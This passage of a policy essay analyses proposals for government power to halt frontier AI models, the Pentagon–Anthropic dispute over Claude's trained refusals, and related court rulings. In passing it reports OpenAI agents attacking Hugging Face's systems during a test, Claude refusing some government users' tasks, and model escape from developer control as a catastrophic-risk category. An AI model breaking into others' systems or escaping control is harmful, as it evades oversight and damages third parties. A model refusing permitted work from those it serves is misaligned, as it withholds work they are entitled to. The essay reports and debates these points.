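The AI Kill Switch Act has a different gap and might not cover the attack that prompted it. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed its agents' attack on Hugging Face. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), it covers only systems that companies offer to others, and only incidents outside structured testing. The attack began in a test of an unreleased model. This gap is a reason to give a regulator room to tighten or loosen the rules, but not a reason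 to leave the decision to companies, because their own release rules had the same gap.

Dean Ball, who helped draft the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, worries more about concentrated power. He argues in *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch* that AI's risks are too varied for one licensing body, which would also face political pressure from the industry and its opponents. He thinks nationalisation would be worse. Foreign nationals make up to half of the research staff at leading developers, and a secret government project might not be able to employ them. But he doesn't want to leave the companies alone, and suggests that private organisations do much of the verification of safety claims.

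Officials could also use their power over AI companies for purposes that have little to do with safety. In *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*, Londono (2026) warns that the government's power to sanction these companies has few clear limits and so endangers constitutionally protected expression. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic is the best test of that fear so far.

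### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic had a $200 million Pentagon contract and was the first frontier developer to put its models on classified government networks, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. The Pentagon began using Claude in March 2025 under a usage policy for government customers. Six months later it insisted on the freedom to use the model for "all lawful uses". Anthropic says it then gave up all its restrictions except those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. That account comes from a court filing summarised in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*.

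The negotiations failed, and in March 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The Pentagon ordered the company's products removed from its systems within 180 days and barred contractors from using them in Pentagon work.

People usually discuss a developer's internal rules as a substitute for missing laws. Anthropic's two limits served that purpose by ruling out uses that the law might allow. They also restrained the government itself, which laws on frontier AI may not do. The FRONTIER Act, for example, excludes lawful federal activity from its definition of catastrophic risk. Under such a law, a company's own limits could be the only AI-specific rules against a dangerous but legal government use.

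Anthropic could enforce its limits through a contract, which the Pentagon could read, negotiate or dispute in court. It could also train Claude to refuse certain tasks, in which case the refusal would come when someone needed the model. This second method troubled the federal appeals court in Washington, which voted two to one on September 25 to uphold the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon could reasonably worry that a critical defence system might "fail to engage", according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. Claude had already refused some tasks from government users, and the two sides had also argued about whether the contract barred Claude's use in an overseas military operation.

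A federal court in California had ruled for Anthropic a month earlier, on a parallel designation under a different law. The two laws define a supply-chain risk differently:

- The law in the California case requires sabotage or subversion by "an adversary". The judge found that this didn't describe a company openly enforcing the terms of its contract.
- The law in the Washington case covers "any person" who might "manipulate" how a product works. The majority held that training a model to refuse tasks counts as manipulation, whatever the company's motive.

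The courts also disagreed about whether the Pentagon had retaliated against Anthropic. The California judge found that the Pentagon had violated Anthropic's right to free speech. The appeals court majority in Washington found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its views on AI policy. Anthropic asked the full appeals court to reconsider in October, and the government opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

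Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, praised the ruling because it meant "no private company will insert their opinions in the chain of command". His objection is a serious one, because voters can remove the politicians who command the armed forces but not Anthropic's executives. An AI company can also train its model to refuse orders, a power that tank makers don't have over their tanks. Many people would sympathise with a company that used this power to limit mass surveillance, but another company could use it to obstruct an operation in a country where it did a lot of business.

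"Veto" is still too strong a word for what Anthropic had. The company could withhold its own model, but it couldn't stop the Pentagon from buying another or from building autonomous weapons without Claude. A refusal becomes more like a veto when few companies make a comparable product or when the military already depends on one of them, and both are real possibilities with frontier AI.

The Pentagon had good reason not to rely on a model that might refuse an order, but it could have simply ended the contract. The designation went further and cost Anthropic business with other defence contractors. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who dissented, wrote that a contractor in this position must now agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being called a national security threat. A company is much less free to refuse work if the customer can punish it for refusing. On the evidence so far, a developer's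 internal rules can restrain a government only if the developer's leaders are willing to accept heavy losses, and only for the developer's own models.

The dispute also affects the argument about safety regulation. Under most of the proposals before Congress, the federal government could stop a model. An administration that wanted a company to drop a contract term could then threaten to hold up its next release. That risk is a good reason to specify in law which official can act, what the official has to prove, and how quickly a court can review the decision.

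### Who could stop a model under each proposal

The government already has some power to stop a model, as the June order against Fable 5 showed. *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (The News International) discusses that order alongside a bill that Anthropic has drafted and shared with members of Congress. *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) compares the public positions of five companies, and *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three congressional bills that the companies didn't write.

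| Proposal | Who could stop a model? | At what stage? | On what evidence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's draft bill | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | Release or use | A foreseeable, imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage |
| Google's plan | No official, since the developer certifies its own model to an industry-funded body | Before the release of a significantly more capable model | The developer's certification |
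| OpenAI's plan | Not specified; a federal centre would run tests | Not specified | Test results |
| Meta's plan | Nobody outside the company | Officials would see models during training | None, because it provides no power to stop a model |
| FRONTIER Act, as introduced | The Commerce Secretary | Development, internal use or release | A finding of imminent catastrophic risk |
| MONITOR Act | A new regulator in the Commerce Department | Before release | The developer fails to win approval, based on checks by independent organisations |
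| SAFE AI Act, discussion draft | The Commerce Secretary | Before internal use or release | Government tests show unacceptable danger |

Anthropic's draft would make it hard for the government to suspend a model. The government would have to convince a judge that a disaster was close, and the danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. No other federal agency could suspend a model. The company's earlier statements were broader. Pielemeier and colleagues describe a new agency that could itself block a model posing a "significant risk" of catastrophic harm, even if the risk wasn't imminent. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) notes that none of the incidents developers have recently disclosed caused over $1 billion in damage or widespread deaths, but the draft's test is about future harm, so the government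 wouldn't have to wait for a disaster.

The June order would probably have failed under this draft, because the Commerce Department would have needed to show that Fable 5 posed an imminent risk on that scale, and the vulnerabilities behind the order were fairly simple. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* quotes Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, who called the draft "pretty reasonable" and more than other developers had done. He also considered it weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

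The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary act before going to court. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, a provisional order would expire after 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and each renewal would need a new finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and then appeal to the courts. Defying an order could cost up to $10 million a day for each violation. Anthropic's requirement that the government go to a judge first better protects companies from political pressure, but the FRONTIER Act's approach is better suited to an emergency, such as agents already breaking into other companies' systems.

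Under the bill's second, broader test, the largest developers would have to hire a licensed organisation to assess whether they had reduced a model's risks enough for its expected benefits to outweigh them. Suppose a model has a one in 10,000 chance of causing an accident that kills a million people. If the assessor simply multiplies the two numbers, the expected loss is 100 lives, which a developer might set against the lives its model could save through medical research. Many people would reject that trade even if they accepted the estimates. Technical knowledge can improve the estimates, but whether to accept the trade is a political choice. A poor result on this test wouldn't by itself let the Secretary issue an emergency order, because that requires imminent danger.

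Google proposes a Federal AI Regulation Organization, which the industry would fund and the government would supervise. Established audit firms would check each year whether a company had followed its own procedures. The plan would bring in money and expertise quickly, but the developer would still judge its own model before release. Ramos objects to a similar plan from Demis Hassabis, who recently stepped down as head of Google DeepMind. She thinks it would give companies too much influence over how the oversight body is run and financed.

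OpenAI wants to build up the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, but doesn't address whether the centre should be able to halt a release. Without that power, testing can easily become a formality. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises a framework under which the centre would have to test models before release but couldn't block them, and developers could release a model if the centre missed its deadline. An understaffed centre would then have little effect, however dangerous the model was.

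Mark Zuckerberg argues that delaying a release "even by a month" could cost the United States its lead. Meta would instead give the government partly trained models and technical staff during training. Officials would have the advantage of learning about a model earlier than under Google's plan, but they would have no new power to act on what they learned. At the other extreme, Microsoft proposed in 2023 that a new regulator license both powerful models and the data centres that train them.

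### Who has to prove what

The most important difference between these proposals is who bears the burden of proof. Under Anthropic's draft and the FRONTIER Act, the government has to show that a model is dangerous. Under the MONITOR Act, introduced by Senator Adam Schiff, a developer can't release an advanced model until the government approves it. Evidence about frontier models is often ambiguous, so this choice could decide many cases. METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress had sped up by a factor of 1.9 would be a weak basis for an emergency order, but it could easily be enough to delay approval.

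Licensing is difficult because tests can show that a model has a dangerous ability but can't prove that it lacks one. A regulator that demanded proof of safety would have to refuse every model, so in practice it would accept weaker evidence, and companies would lobby over the standard. Requiring approval makes most sense for decisions that are hard to reverse or hard for outsiders to see, such as publishing a model's weights or using a powerful model to build its successor. It makes less sense for a model that stays on the company's servers, because the company can withdraw it if something goes wrong.

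The SAFE AI Act goes furthest towards covering those less visible decisions. Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy have published it as a discussion draft, and it's the only one of the three bills with current sponsors from both parties. Government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models before staff could use them. The government could also limit how fast capabilities grow and require a certain level of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues think would allow it to ban fully automated AI research. Most of this would take effect only after 18 months, though the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately.

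Hashim and colleagues regard the MONITOR Act's licences as a formal version of what the Trump administration already does. That weakens the argument that legislation would give officials a dangerous new power, because they already have a good deal of power over frontier models and no law written for the purpose limits how they use it. A statute with a defined test, a deadline and a right of appeal could protect companies as well as the public, provided it also stopped officials from using their existing powers instead. The FRONTIER Act tries to do this by making its emergency orders the only way for a federal official to restrict a model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk.

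Other members of Congress would intervene later or more broadly. Lieu and Moran's bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after a company reports a serious incident. Representative Pramila Jayapal has proposed requiring every AI company to hold a federal charter, renewed every ten years, and to prove high-risk systems safe in government test facilities before releasing them. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) reports that companies would also have to give board seats to a safety specialist, a union representative and a public-interest advocate. Jayapal's plan would change who makes decisions inside the company as well as who can overrule them. So far it is a framework that hasn't been introduced as a bill, and it doesn't define an AI company.

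Rather than wait for Congress, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco on November 12. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that they want to block further development of the most advanced models. If they won, a judge could stop a model before it was built, which few of the proposals in Congress would allow. They would have to show that the companies broke California's laws against unfair business practices, and they rely partly on warnings from the companies' own leaders that AI could threaten humanity. A court can hear people whom neither the companies nor the administration consulted, but it would have to apply a general business law to a decision about the whole industry, without a safety standard from the legislature.

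Congress may be more willing to write such a standard from January, when Democrats take control of both chambers. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) puts their majorities at at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. They would still be four votes short of the 60 that most bills need in the Senate, and well short of the two-thirds needed in each chamber to override a veto by President Trump, who prefers that companies police themselves.
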